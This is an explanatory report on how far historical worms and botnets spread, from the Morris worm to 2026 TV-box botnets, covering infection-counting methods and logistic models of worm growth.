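# How close malware has come to infecting the whole world at once, and what stopped it

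## What global simultaneous compromise means and how infections are counted

Malware is software that harms the computers it runs on or gives someone else control of them. A global simultaneous compromise would mean a single attacker controlling most of the world's servers, office machines, home computers and connected devices at once. Some malware has spread around the world within hours, but none has ever given an attacker that much control.

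The largest outbreaks stopped far short of infecting the whole world at once, for reasons that range from firewalls to mistakes by the attackers. Defenders built most of the barriers to stop human intruders and fairly simple programs. It is less clear which barriers would stop an autonomous attacker, an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack without human direction. To answer that, we first need to know how close past outbreaks came, which is hard to establish because published counts of a single outbreak have differed by a factor of 300.

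### Worms, botnets and the flaws they use

A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) contrasts worms with viruses and Trojan horses, which rely on somebody to open a file or run a program. A worm needs a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its settings that lets an attacker in. The software's maker can remove the flaw with a *patch*, a change to the program, but the patch protects only machines whose owners install it. Microsoft released the patch against the Code Red worm 23 days before its main outbreak in July 2001, and the worm still infected more than 359,000 machines.

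A *botnet* is a set of infected machines that one operator controls and can order to send spam, flood a website with traffic or steal bank details. Worms are only one way to build a botnet. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) describes Torpig, a botnet that infected machines through ordinary websites that criminals had altered.

In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker tampers with software or an update at its maker or distributor, and customers install it themselves because they trust it.

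### Share of what, and when

A headline that a worm has infected a million computers leaves out the total that the million is part of and the period over which infections were counted.

Infections can be measured as a share of the *vulnerable population*, all the machines that a given piece of malware could infect if it reached them. Worms can infect a very large share. When Code Red returned on 1 August 2001, its growth was slowing by late afternoon because nearly every susceptible machine had it, and by midnight Moore and colleagues had seen about 275,000 addresses spreading it.

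A worm's infection rate depends on which machines are counted. Suppose 4 billion machines are online and 400,000 of them run a certain program. A worm that infects all 400,000 has reached 100% of its vulnerable population but only 0.01% of all connected machines. Reported percentages often use some other base. According to Datamation, the antivirus firm Panda Security found the Conficker worm on almost 6% of the two million computers it had scanned during the outbreak. Panda's users were not a random sample of the world's machines, so that figure does not show what share of all computers was infected.

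Another measure is the number of machines that an outbreak holds at one moment. The peak of that number is its *infection ceiling*. Owners clean some machines while the malware infects others, so a botnet can infect a great many computers over time without ever holding more than a fraction of them at once. Stone-Gross and colleagues distinguish the two counts with terms from earlier work. A botnet's *footprint* is every machine it has ever infected, and its *live population* is the machines in contact with the operator's server at the same time.

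Global simultaneous compromise is a matter of the live population as a share of all connected machines. Most published figures give neither.

Even an attacker who had infected every computer on Earth could command only the ones that were switched on, so "one moment" can't be taken too strictly. Torpig's live population peaked at nine in the morning Pacific time, when the most people in the United States and Europe were online, and was lowest twelve hours later. Code Red's numbers rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell as people shut down their office computers for the night. This was odd for a worm that attacked web server software, and Moore and colleagues suspected that the owners of these desktop machines did not know they were running a web server.

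### Telescopes and sinkholes

Nobody can inspect every computer, so researchers count infections from the traffic that infected machines give off.

A *network telescope* is a block of Internet addresses with no machines behind them. Nobody has a good reason to send anything there, so the traffic that arrives is stray. It comes from mistyped addresses, attacks elsewhere, and worms probing addresses at random. CAIDA, the research group that runs the UCSD Network Telescope in San Diego, has described it as covering one 256th of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses in IPv4, the older and still widespread addressing system.

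*Hunting in the Dark* (2025) gives the chance that one random probe lands in a telescope of *k* addresses as *k*/2³². Each machine infected with Code Red sent about 11 probes a second, so a telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses would catch a probe from it every 23 seconds on average. A telescope of 65,000 addresses would catch one about every hour and forty minutes on average. Moore and colleagues counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two probes to unused addresses, which helped screen out traffic with forged sender addresses. They treated their running total as a lower bound because a telescope catches only a sample of the probes.

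Researchers still use telescopes, and *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) applied one to a wave of attacks on web software. But telescopes rely on large blocks of unused addresses, which have become rare as IPv4 fills up. The newer IPv6 has too many addresses for random scanning to be practical, and *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) explains that a telescope there has to simulate activity to attract scanners. Telescopes may also miss malware that arrives by e-mail, since it may never probe a random address.

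A *sinkhole* is a server run by defenders that infected machines are made to report to. Machines in the Torpig botnet looked for their operator at web addresses that changed with the date. Stone-Gross and colleagues worked out which addresses were coming up, registered them before the criminals did, and in early 2009 received the whole botnet's reports for ten days, until the operators changed the scheme. Each machine sent an identifier that Torpig derived mostly from the machine's hard disk. A sinkhole gives a much better view than a telescope because it covers every machine that reports in and can tell most of them apart, but it works only where defenders can take over the place the machines report to.

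### Why the counts go wrong

Most telescopes and many sinkholes record IP addresses, which are a poor proxy for machines. Internet providers assign addresses to customers temporarily and often change them, sometimes within hours, so one infected laptop can be counted as dozens of infections. Stone-Gross and colleagues found one machine that changed its address 694 times in ten days, and 706 machines that used more than 100 addresses each.

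In August 2001, Moore and colleagues counted two million addresses infected with Code Red over two weeks, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. For each network, they compared the two-week total with the largest number of addresses active within any two hours. In some networks the two numbers matched, which meant that machines there kept their addresses. In many more, the two-week total was up to fifteen times the two-hour maximum. They concluded that counting addresses does not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than a day.

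In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023) quantified the error by counting a worldwide set of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers. Each device has a permanent identifier, so they knew the true number. Counting addresses overstated it by 14% over a day, about twofold over a week and about fivefold over 28 days. The researchers then estimated the size of real botnets from data on how long each provider lets a customer keep an address. The table includes their result for a sample of Hajime, a botnet of household devices.

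| Outbreak | Period | Addresses seen | Machines | Active at one time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 2–16 August 2001 | about 2,000,000 | unknown | 143,000 | Moore and colleagues |
| Torpig | 10 days, 2009 | 1,247,642 | 182,914 | about 49,000 | Stone-Gross and colleagues |
| Hajime (sample) | 28 days, 2018 | 33,496 | about 7,300 | about 3,200 | Böck and colleagues |

Counting Torpig's addresses over a long period would have given a figure 25 times the number of machines its operator could command at a typical moment. Counting over a shorter period removes most of this error. Within a single hour, the number of addresses and the number of machines differed by only 1.3%.

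Address sharing has the opposite effect and makes counts too low. A home or office router usually puts all the machines behind it on one public address, and some providers do the same with whole groups of customers, so ten infected computers can look like one from outside. Moore and colleagues tried to detect shared addresses by their higher probe rates, but machines and connections varied too much in speed for this to work. For Hajime, Böck and colleagues could use the botnet's own identifiers, and found that 9.5% of its addresses had two or more infections at the same time. There is no general method for counting the machines behind a shared address, so short-window counts, though still the best available, are probably somewhat low.

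Some of the confusion comes from causes other than addresses. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, blamed the contradictory figures of the time on the term "botnet size", which nobody had properly defined. One botnet they tracked appeared to have 48,500 members over the whole tracking period, but never more than 3,000 were on its server at once. Operators also distorted the count by having one machine log in as several copies of itself, or by temporarily lending machines to another botnet. The researchers advised stating the counting method along with any figure, but few press reports have done so.

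### The Storm botnet: 160,000 or 50 million

Estimates of how many computers Storm infected varied widely. The malware appeared in January 2007 in e-mails with headlines about deadly weather in Europe. Most people called it a worm, but victims had to open an attachment to be infected. That October, *Gathering "Storm" Superworm Poses Grave Threat to PC Nets* (Schneier, 2007) mentioned estimates of between 1 million and 50 million infected computers. Two weeks later, *Storm Worm Now Just a Squall* (McMillan, 2007) reported that Brandon Enright, an analyst at the University of California, San Diego, who had tracked Storm since the summer, estimated its size at about 160,000 computers, with 20,000 available at any one time.

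Part of the gap reflected a real decline. Enright thought that Storm had held about 1.5 million PCs in July, about 200,000 of them accessible at once, before antivirus firms and Microsoft's removal tool reduced it. Another part came from the difference between PCs ever infected and PCs still infected. Enright also guessed that 15 million PCs had caught Storm at some point in its nine months and that the vast majority were clean again. In 2007, then, 15 million, 1.5 million, 200,000 and 20,000 were all defensible figures, depending on what one counted and when, but 50 million matches none of them.

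The rest came from how people counted. Storm's machines found one another through a peer-to-peer network, in which each member keeps a list of some others. Researchers could "crawl" it by asking one machine for its list, then asking every machine on that list for its own, and so on. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues (2008), in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, showed that a naive crawl over a typical day would find more than 900,000 identifiers and more than 300,000 addresses, when the real number of bots was probably below 40,000. At one moment in February 2008, their own crawler was tracking 290,262 entries, only 13% of which behaved like working members of the botnet.

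They could check this because a programming error limited Storm's software to 32,767 different identifiers, so nearly all of those 900,000 must have come from something else. Some belonged to impostors, many of whom were other researchers. Enright, Voelker and colleagues (2008), in *Storm*, repeated a conference joke that Storm would one day shrink to a handful of real bots with many researchers fighting over them. They also sorted the outsiders on the network into types, including peers that answered every query by listing peers that did not exist.

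People who estimate botnet sizes also have plenty of incentive to exaggerate, according to a study by ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, that eWeek covered in March 2011.

### A limit on what one flaw can do

Counting says how far an outbreak went. A rough upper bound on how far it *could* go needs only three numbers, as long as the attack depends on a single flaw:

infected share of all machines ≤ (share running the flawed software) × (share of those without the patch) × (share of those the attack can reach)

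As an example with invented numbers, if 70% of the world's computers run the vulnerable software, 30% of those lack the patch, and the attack can reach 5% of those unpatched machines, the bound is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0105. Even though most computers run the software, the attack could infect at most about 1% of them.

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. For an attacker to compromise half of all machines through one flaw, each factor must be above 50%, or about 79% if all three are equal. In a *zero-day* attack, which happens before the maker has issued any patch, the middle factor rises to 100%, but the bound in the example is still only 3.5%.

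Reach is the hardest of the three factors to estimate because it changes during an outbreak. A machine that outsiders cannot contact directly may still be reachable through one that they can. Among the machines infected with Code Red, Moore and colleagues found 390 addresses from a range reserved for private networks. They thought it likely that the worm had entered through a second connection or a neighbouring machine, and that it had infected many more internal machines that the telescope could not detect. The estimate of reach has to include everything an attack can reach through machines it has already infected, or the bound will be too low.

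An attacker who can exploit many flaws is not subject to this limit. Ten flaws that each opened a different 1% of the world's machines would together open 10%, though in practice the groups would overlap and the total would be smaller. The limit also doesn't apply to an attack delivered through trusted updates, because the machines fetch the malware themselves, even if they are fully patched and block incoming connections. The share infected then depends on how many machines accept updates from the compromised source and install one before somebody notices. In the example, that could be as much as the full 70%.

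## The largest infections on record

The first worm to spread across the Internet probably infected the largest share of it. In one night in November 1988, it infected between 2% and 10% of the about 60,000 computers then online. The big botnets of 2025 and 2026 have held hundreds or thousands of times as many machines, but none has held even 1% of those now connected.

### The Morris worm

According to the BBC's *WannaCry and the malware hall of fame* (2017), Robert T. Morris, a computer science student, wrote a small program to find out how big the Internet had grown. It was released at 5:01 p.m. on Wednesday, 2 November 1988, according to mail logs at Cornell University, and the second infection came three minutes later. Two people at Harvard thought it had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead, and Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*,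 did not settle the question.

The Internet was then made up of more than 500 research networks with nobody in overall charge. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the worm got in through flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and a convenience setting that let users of one computer into another without a password. About three-quarters of the machines on the Internet ran some version of the Unix operating system, but the worm could run only on Sun-3 and VAX computers with Berkeley's version of Unix or a close relative.

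By nine that evening the Morris worm had reached Stanford and the RAND Corporation. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which records a meeting of some 75 researchers and officials the following week, gives Cliff Stoll of Harvard's figure of about 1,000 infected machines by four in the morning. At ten past three, Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab had posted a notice for colleagues: "we suspect that whole internet is infected by now". That overestimated the spread by at least a factor of ten, but it must have looked reasonable from inside an infected laboratory.

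A programming mistake exposed the worm. Morris had included a check to keep it off machines that already had a copy, but the check often failed, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a crawl. Eichin and Rochlis considered this mistake critical to the worm's failure, because it led people to notice the worm and fight back.

There was some confusion in the response. Many sites disconnected from the network, and some shut off their e-mail, which Eichin and Rochlis called a serious mistake because news of the worm and its cure travelled by e-mail. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm, but it took more than a day to reach MIT. Berkeley sent out a first fix just before six that morning. Late in the morning, the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the main research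 network for almost a day. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, and GAO found no lasting damage.

### Six thousand out of sixty thousand

Most histories of the worm give the same figure, 6,000 infected computers out of 60,000. *With Microscope and Tweezers* was written by people who were at MIT when that figure originated.

On the Thursday evening, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who both held senior computing posts at MIT, told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 hosts (computers with their own network address) and that the worm had infected an estimated 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10% was "a pure guess", although it seemed reasonable at the time. Applying that rate to the whole Internet gave 6,000 machines. Some reporters explained the calculation, but many presented the guess as a minimum, writing that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

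The best-known number in the history of worms was therefore extrapolated from about 200 machines at MIT that nobody had counted. Even a careful count there would have been a poor guide to the other 58,000 hosts, because sites differed in how many vulnerable machines they had, as GAO pointed out. Project Athena, MIT's campus computing system, had switched off one of the features that the worm exploited, and none of its production servers were infected. The worm attacked only one or two machines at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. By contrast, an early message from Stanford reported the worm on "most of the campus UNIX machines", of which there were about 2,500.

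GAO also reported a competing estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers, from a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the Internet. If the Stanford message was right, that campus alone had more than 1,250 infected computers, so the bottom of the Harvard range is too low. But the message was a first impression, and some of those 2,500 machines were probably makes the worm couldn't run on. Fifteen years later, Spafford estimated in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that 3,000 to 6,000 machines were infected at the height of the attack, or 5% to 10% of the Internet.

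The 60,000 figure is better supported. Mark Lottor of SRI International, a research institute in California, used a program to count the machines listed in the Internet's directory of names. He reported about 60,000 at a meeting in Ann Arbor a few weeks before the worm appeared. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) later gave the whole series, with 56,000 hosts in October 1988 and 80,000 in January 1989. A straight line between those two counts gives a little over 60,000 for early November.

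Lottor regarded his totals as minimums because some sites refused to provide their lists and others did not list every machine. If the true total was higher, the worm infected a smaller share of machines than his totals imply. He also counted machines that outsiders could not contact directly. They belong in a share of all machines online, but including them understates the share the worm infected among machines it could reach.

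The lowest and highest of these counts are 1.7% and 10% of 60,000 hosts, a range that would be hard to narrow now. The share infected at the same time probably came close to the total share, because the worm did most of its spreading within half a day and cleanup took about two days.

Still, hardly any of the tens of millions of personal computers in use in 1988 were on the Internet. Gateways connected the Internet to other kinds of network, but Eichin and Rochlis noted that the infection never got past them. The 6,000 infected machines made up far less than 0.1% of the world's computers.

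### ILOVEYOU and the claim of a tenth

ILOVEYOU has the highest infection count that the press has commonly given for a single outbreak. According to the BBC, it caused more than 50 million infections in almost two weeks of May 2000.

ILOVEYOU arrived as an e-mail attachment, usually from someone the recipient knew. GAO's *Information Security* (2000) explained that the message did nothing unless the recipient opened the attachment. Opening it on a Windows computer sent the same e-mail to everyone in the victim's address book. Because every infection needed a person's help, ILOVEYOU was not strictly a worm. GAO called it both a virus and a worm, while Spafford thought it was closer to a Trojan horse.

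The ILOVEYOU worm needed a person to open it, but this did little to slow its spread because the subject line made people curious and the sender was often a friend or colleague. Its victims included the CIA, the Pentagon and the British Parliament. Investigators traced it to the Philippines, which had no law against computer misuse, so its makers escaped prosecution.

Many retellings also include the claim that ILOVEYOU infected a tenth of all computers connected to the Internet. If 50 million were infected, 500 million must have been online for this to be true, and neither number is reliable.

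The BBC gave no method for the figure of 50 million ILOVEYOU infections. The number of computers infected may have been lower, because a PC that had been cleaned could be infected again by a message from another colleague. The figure also covers nearly two weeks, so it is a cumulative total rather than the number of computers infected at any one time. The 50 million once reported for the Storm botnet was not based on a sound count either.

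The total number of computers online is no easier to establish. Host surveys like Lottor's count machines with a registered name and address, but ILOVEYOU attacked Windows PCs in homes and offices, many of which dialled in for an hour at a time or shared an address with others. Halving the number infected to 25 million lowers the claimed share to 5%, while halving the number online to 250 million raises it to 20%. It is plausible that a tenth were infected at some point in those two weeks, but nobody has shown it, and the share infected at any one moment was presumably lower.

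### Botnets that came in the box

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 consist mainly of household devices, above all cheap Android television boxes. Many of their operators make money by using the devices as *residential proxies*, which means renting out the owners' Internet connections to strangers, whose traffic then appears to come from an ordinary home. Most of these devices had the malware on them when their owners first plugged them in, or got it with an app, rather than catching it from another machine.

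BadBox 2.0 is the largest infection on record. In July 2025, Google sued its unidentified operators in New York and said the botnet had compromised more than ten million devices, including streaming boxes, projectors and tablets, Android Authority reported. PC Gamer also cited the security firm Human's figure of more than one million. The coverage does not explain the tenfold difference, though both organisations had good access to the botnet.

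The malware reached the boxes by two reported routes, neither of which involved one infected box attacking another. *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (Schneier, 2025) says the operators installed it before sale. *Google is taking the hackers to court over a major Android fraud* (Bonggolto) relays the FBI's account of the second route, in which people install apps with hidden backdoors while setting up the device.

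The Popa botnet supplied the connections that NetNut, one of the world's largest residential proxy services, sold to its customers. The FBI and Google disrupted it in July 2026. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) puts the botnet's size at more than two million devices. Popa came as a software kit inside off-brand televisions, streaming boxes and unofficial apps. In a single week of June 2026, Google found at least 316 groups of attackers using NetNut connections.

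Google said the action had shrunk "the available pool of devices for the proxy operator by millions". NetNut's owner, the Israeli company Alarum Technologies, had marketed its software as a way for people to share their bandwidth by consent, but independent reviewers found no clear consent prompt in the apps that carried it. Alarum said it would cooperate fully with law enforcement. Google said the proxy industry was expanding rapidly, so more botnets of this kind are likely.

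Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2 November 2026) reports that Google and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes the week before. Google concluded "with high confidence" that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer of Android boxes, had built and run the botnet for profit. Videostrong sold access to criminal affiliates and loaded their malware onto its own customers' boxes.

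The boxes had passed Google's security tests because the malware loaded only after the buyer first switched the device on. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google has since closed that gap, and that the same malware turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and remote healthcare devices. Google has banned the manufacturer, according to *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026). *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet Enrolled in 1.3 Million Boxes* (Hunt, 2026) names Japan's National Police Agency among Google's partners.

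The figure of 1.3 million is probably low. Ben Brundage, the founder of Synthient, a firm that tracks proxy services and helped in the operation, called it "highly conservative". Google also seized the web addresses from which Videostrong's affiliates controlled their own malware, and expected this to cut off at least ten million more devices. The affiliates had infected these devices, which are not XCPE boxes, through other channels.

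A botnet of devices infected at the factory grows only as fast as the devices sell. One brand in which Synthient found Videostrong's malware quickly became popular in 2023, after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it. The size of such a botnet is also limited, because a manufacturer can infect only the boxes it makes.

Kimwolf was different because it infected devices after people had bought them. Its operators launched it in October 2025 using an older botnet, Aisuru, and it then reached devices inside home networks, which outsiders normally cannot connect to. Krebs explains that it exploited a flaw in the residential proxy services. Through a television box that already had proxy software, Kimwolf could reach other devices in the same home. Of the four, Kimwolf comes closest to a worm, but it depended on proxy software that someone else had installed.

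Counts of devices infected by Kimwolf vary, though less than those for BadBox 2.0. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Chinese security laboratory XLab had found at least 1.8 million infected televisions, boxes and tablets in December 2025, and CyberScoop reported that the total had passed two million by January. Akamai, which helped take the botnets down, gave only a range of one to four million devices for Aisuru and Kimwolf. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, with Canadian and German authorities, dismantled the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the four had infected more than three million devices altogether.

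According to Krebs, Rebecca Day of the FBI's Anchorage office said the agencies had "disrupted criminal infrastructure used to carry out large-scale DDoS attacks". DDoS attacks knock a website or network offline by flooding it with traffic. By then, Kimwolf had begun to break up. Synthient had published the flaw on 2 January, and dozens of proxy services had fixed it.

One box can belong to several of these botnets, so adding their sizes together could count it more than once. XCPE boxes downloaded software from proxy companies including NetNut, the service behind Popa, and Google's further ten million devices may well include some from BadBox 2.0.

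### Growing counts, shrinking shares

Converting these counts into shares requires knowing how many machines were online each year. Lottor's series covers the time of the Morris worm, and *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994* (Savetz, 1994) lists 2,217,000 hosts for January 1994. Host counts became less useful after that, as the Internet filled with home PCs, machines behind routers and eventually phones.

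The table therefore gives a share only for the Morris worm, and an upper limit for some later outbreaks. The limits for Slammer and Witty use the 1994 total, because the Internet has only grown since then. Those from 2016 onwards use two billion devices, which is well below any serious estimate. A dash marks a share that cannot be calculated reliably. The last column gives the number of machines online at which the infected ones would have made up exactly 5%, a value in the middle of the Morris worm's range. The counts for Slammer, Blaster, Witty, Sality, Mirai and WannaCry are the commonly cited ones, rounded.

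| Outbreak | Best count | How counted | Time to peak | Share of machines online | Total online at which it would be 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000–6,000 | a guess at MIT; a survey of users | about half a day | 2–10% | 20,000–120,000 |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | 50 million infections | no method given by the BBC | under two weeks | – | 1 billion |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | network telescope | under 14 hours | – | 7 million |
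| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000 | network telescope | about 10 minutes | under 4% | 1.5 million |
| Blaster, 2003 | 8 million | Microsoft's clean-up tool, over months | about a day | – | 160 million |
| Witty, 2004 | 12,000 | network telescope | 45 minutes | under 1% | 240,000 |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | up to 15 million | no method given by the BBC | months | – | 300 million |
| Sality, counted in 2011 | 3 million addresses | network telescope | years | – | 60 million |
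| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 | network telescope | about four months | under 1% | 12 million |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 | police estimate | a few days | under 1% | 4 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | no reliable count | – | about a day | – | – |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | 1 million to over 10 million | estimates by Human and Google | shipped infected, or infected at setup | under 1% | 20–200 million |
| Kimwolf, 2025–26 | 2 million | estimates by security firms | about three months | under 1% | 40 million |
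| Popa, 2026 | over 2 million | investigators' estimate | came with devices and apps | under 1% | 40 million |
| XCPE, 2026 | over 1.3 million | Google's estimate | shipped infected | under 1% | 26 million |

By Google's figure, BadBox 2.0 infected at least 1,700 times as many machines as the Morris worm, but the Internet has grown by much more than that. In roughly the first five years after the worm, the Internet grew from 56,000 machines to 2.2 million. The worm's 6,000 infections were about 10% of the machines online at the time, but would have been 0.3% in January 1994.

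Only ILOVEYOU may have infected a share of online computers comparable to the Morris worm's. Fewer than a billion computers were online in 2000, so if it infected 50 million, it reached more than 5%. But the 50 million figure is an unexplained count of infections over two weeks, whereas even the sceptical estimates for the Morris worm refer to machines infected at roughly the same time. Blaster and Conficker each infected millions of machines, but less than 5% of those online, since there were more than 160 million in 2003 and more than 300 million in 2008.

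Recent botnets have not come close to infecting the whole world. On a cautious estimate of 5 billion devices online in 2026, BadBox 2.0's ten million are 0.2%. Adding Kimwolf, Popa, XCPE and Google's further ten million brings the total to about 25 million, or 0.5%, even if no device is counted twice. To match the Morris worm's share, a botnet would need 100 million devices by the lowest estimate of that share and 500 million by the highest. To hold half of all online devices, it would need 2.5 billion, 250 times as many as BadBox 2.0.

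## How fast worms have spread

In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines in less than ten minutes, more than 90% of those it could infect. Code Red took most of a day in July 2001 but infected nearly five times as many. A faster worm reaches its limit sooner, but its speed has much less effect on how many machines it can infect.

### Why growth is exponential and then flattens

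Epidemiologists have long described the spread of disease with an equation that also fits worms. Stuart Staniford, the president of the security firm Silicon Defense, derived it for Code Red in the early hours of 20 July 2001, a few hours after the main outbreak ended. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread*, called his work "late night, hasty math", but later researchers built on it. For a worm that tries Internet addresses at random, the equation is:

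da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and *t* is the time in hours. *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still clean. The left-hand side, da/dt, is how fast *a* grows.

Every infected machine tries to infect others, so growth is proportional to *a*. At the start 1 − *a* is close to 1, so the equation is nearly da/dt = K a, which is exponential growth. Later, more attempts land on machines that already have the worm. Once it has infected half the vulnerable population, each infected machine infects new ones at half its original rate. The table shows the effect with *K* at 1.8, the value Staniford found for Code Red.

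| Share infected | New infections per hour by each infected machine | New infections per hour, as a share of the vulnerable population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.78 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 1.62 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1.8% |

The worm gains machines fastest at the halfway point, and the last few are as slow to find as the first. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve, known as the logistic curve:

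a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

*T* is when the worm has infected half the vulnerable population. With *K* at 1.8, infections rise from 1% to 99% of that population in about five hours.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues give *K* as *rN*/2³², where *r* is the number of random addresses each infected machine probes per hour and *N* is the number of vulnerable machines. *N*/2³² is the chance that a random probe hits a vulnerable machine. When fewer machines are vulnerable, a worm therefore spreads more slowly, in addition to having fewer machines to infect.

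Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads, mainly at the beginning, when a few lucky hits can put it well ahead of its average pace. The same researchers simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80% in 95 of the runs.

The equation assumes that all infected machines work at the same speed, that the network carries everything they send, and that nobody patches, cleans or disconnects any machines while the worm is spreading. Real outbreaks differ from the curve where these assumptions fail.

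### Code Red

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly. Because of a programming error, every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so later copies mostly repeated what the first had already done. Staniford pointed out that such a worm spreads at a roughly constant rate at first, no matter how many machines it has infected.

A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore and colleagues found that it grew exponentially from 11:00 until 16:30, when it was infecting 2,000 new machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to stop on the 20th of each month. It had infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours. About 44% of them were in the United States and 11% in South Korea, with the rest scattered around the world.

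Staniford's data came from Ken Eichmann, who had logged the web probes arriving at an Ohio organisation's network. Overnight, the network received a steady background of about 13,000 probes an hour. From nine in the morning, the hourly counts were 16,819, 36,589, 116,083, 295,348, 466,542 and 520,973, and then they levelled off. The logistic curve fits these numbers well. Later that day, Staniford reported that data from two more sites also gave a rate of about 1.8 new infections an hour.

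### Slammer

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available since July 2002. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that each infected machine could at first infect about seven others a minute, and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. It gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, about 260 times as long.

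Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, while Slammer could send probes as fast as the infected machine's connection allowed. Within about three minutes, infected machines were sending a total of more than 55 million probes a second. Three of the researchers, Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver, had already forecast in 2002 that worms could spread this fast.

The count of 75,000 is a lower bound. The researchers recorded 74,856 addresses in the first half hour, but errors in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored networks.

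Slammer carried no code for stealing or destroying data, so the harm came from its traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, interference with elections, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the trouble started inside the victims' own networks, where one or two infected machines could fill a site's Internet connection and cut off all the others.

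### Counting the doublings

A worm that starts on one machine has infected 2ⁿ machines after *n* doublings. Code Red needed about 18.5 doublings to reach 359,000 machines. At 37 minutes each, they would take 11.4 hours, close to the observed time of just under 14. Slammer needed about 16.2 doublings to reach 75,000 machines. At 8.5 seconds each, they would take 2.3 minutes, but the worm took up to ten.

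The difference for Slammer is mostly due to congestion. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average. At that rate, all 75,000 infected machines would have sent 300 million a second, more than five times the measured peak. But the copies were competing for the same connections, and some networks had shut down under the load. Slammer's growth followed the logistic curve closely until its traffic reached these limits, then slowed abruptly.

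The close match for Code Red is partly luck. If the number of infected machines had doubled only every 37 minutes, about 1,500 machines would have been infected by 16:30, six and a half hours after the start. But by then the worm was infecting 2,000 new machines every minute.

The published doubling times seem to be 1/K, the time one infected machine needs to infect one other. At seven infections a minute, this is 8.6 seconds. For Code Red, Staniford gave a range of 1.6 to 1.8 infections an hour, and at 1.6 it is 37.5 minutes. The number of infected machines doubles sooner, because newly infected machines start infecting others straight away. The equation gives a doubling time of ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. The table compares the two calculations.

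| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Doublings from one machine | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time for all doublings | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| Doubling time from ln 2/K | 23–26 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Time for all doublings | 7–8 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| Observed | under 14 hours | up to 10 minutes |

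The shorter doubling times fit Code Red's first day better. After subtracting background probes, Eichmann's count rose about sevenfold from the hour starting at nine to the hour starting at ten, and more than fourfold in the next. A doubling time of 37 minutes would only have tripled the count each hour. Code Red probably reached half its final size by early evening UTC, and its growth slowed over the remaining hours. Both worms therefore spread faster at the start than their usual descriptions imply, and fell further behind the simple model later.

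### When an infection dies out

The logistic model leaves out cleaning, which can stop an infection altogether. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) studied how cleaning affected the viruses of their day, which spread between PCs mainly on diskettes. They worked at IBM, which had tracked virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs for six years.

In their models, an infection has a birth rate, which is the chance per day that an infected machine passes the virus to another, and a death rate, which is the chance per day that somebody finds the virus on a machine and removes it. If the death rate is higher, the virus may reach a few machines, but it will die out. The *epidemic threshold* is the point at which the two rates are equal.

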